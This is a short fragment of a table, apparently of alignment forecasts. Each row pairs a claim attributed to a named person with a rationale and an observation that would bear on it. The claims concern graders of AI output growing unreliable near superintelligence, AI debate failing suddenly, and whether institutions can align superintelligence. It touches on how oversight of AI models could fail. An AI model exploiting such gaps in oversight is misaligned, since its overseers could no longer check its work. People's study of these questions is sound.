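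| Better graders help for a few model generations | Christiano | Grading becomes unreliable as models approach superintelligence | One method stays accurate over several generations while the gap between judge and model grows |
| Debate may fail without warning | Collman | Dangerous abilities can appear suddenly | Researchers correctly predict, for several new models, when debate will stop working |
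| Current institutions cannot align superintelligence | Yudkowsky | The task demands more competence than existing institutions have | Several companies hold back more capable models until demanding tests of their oversight succeed |
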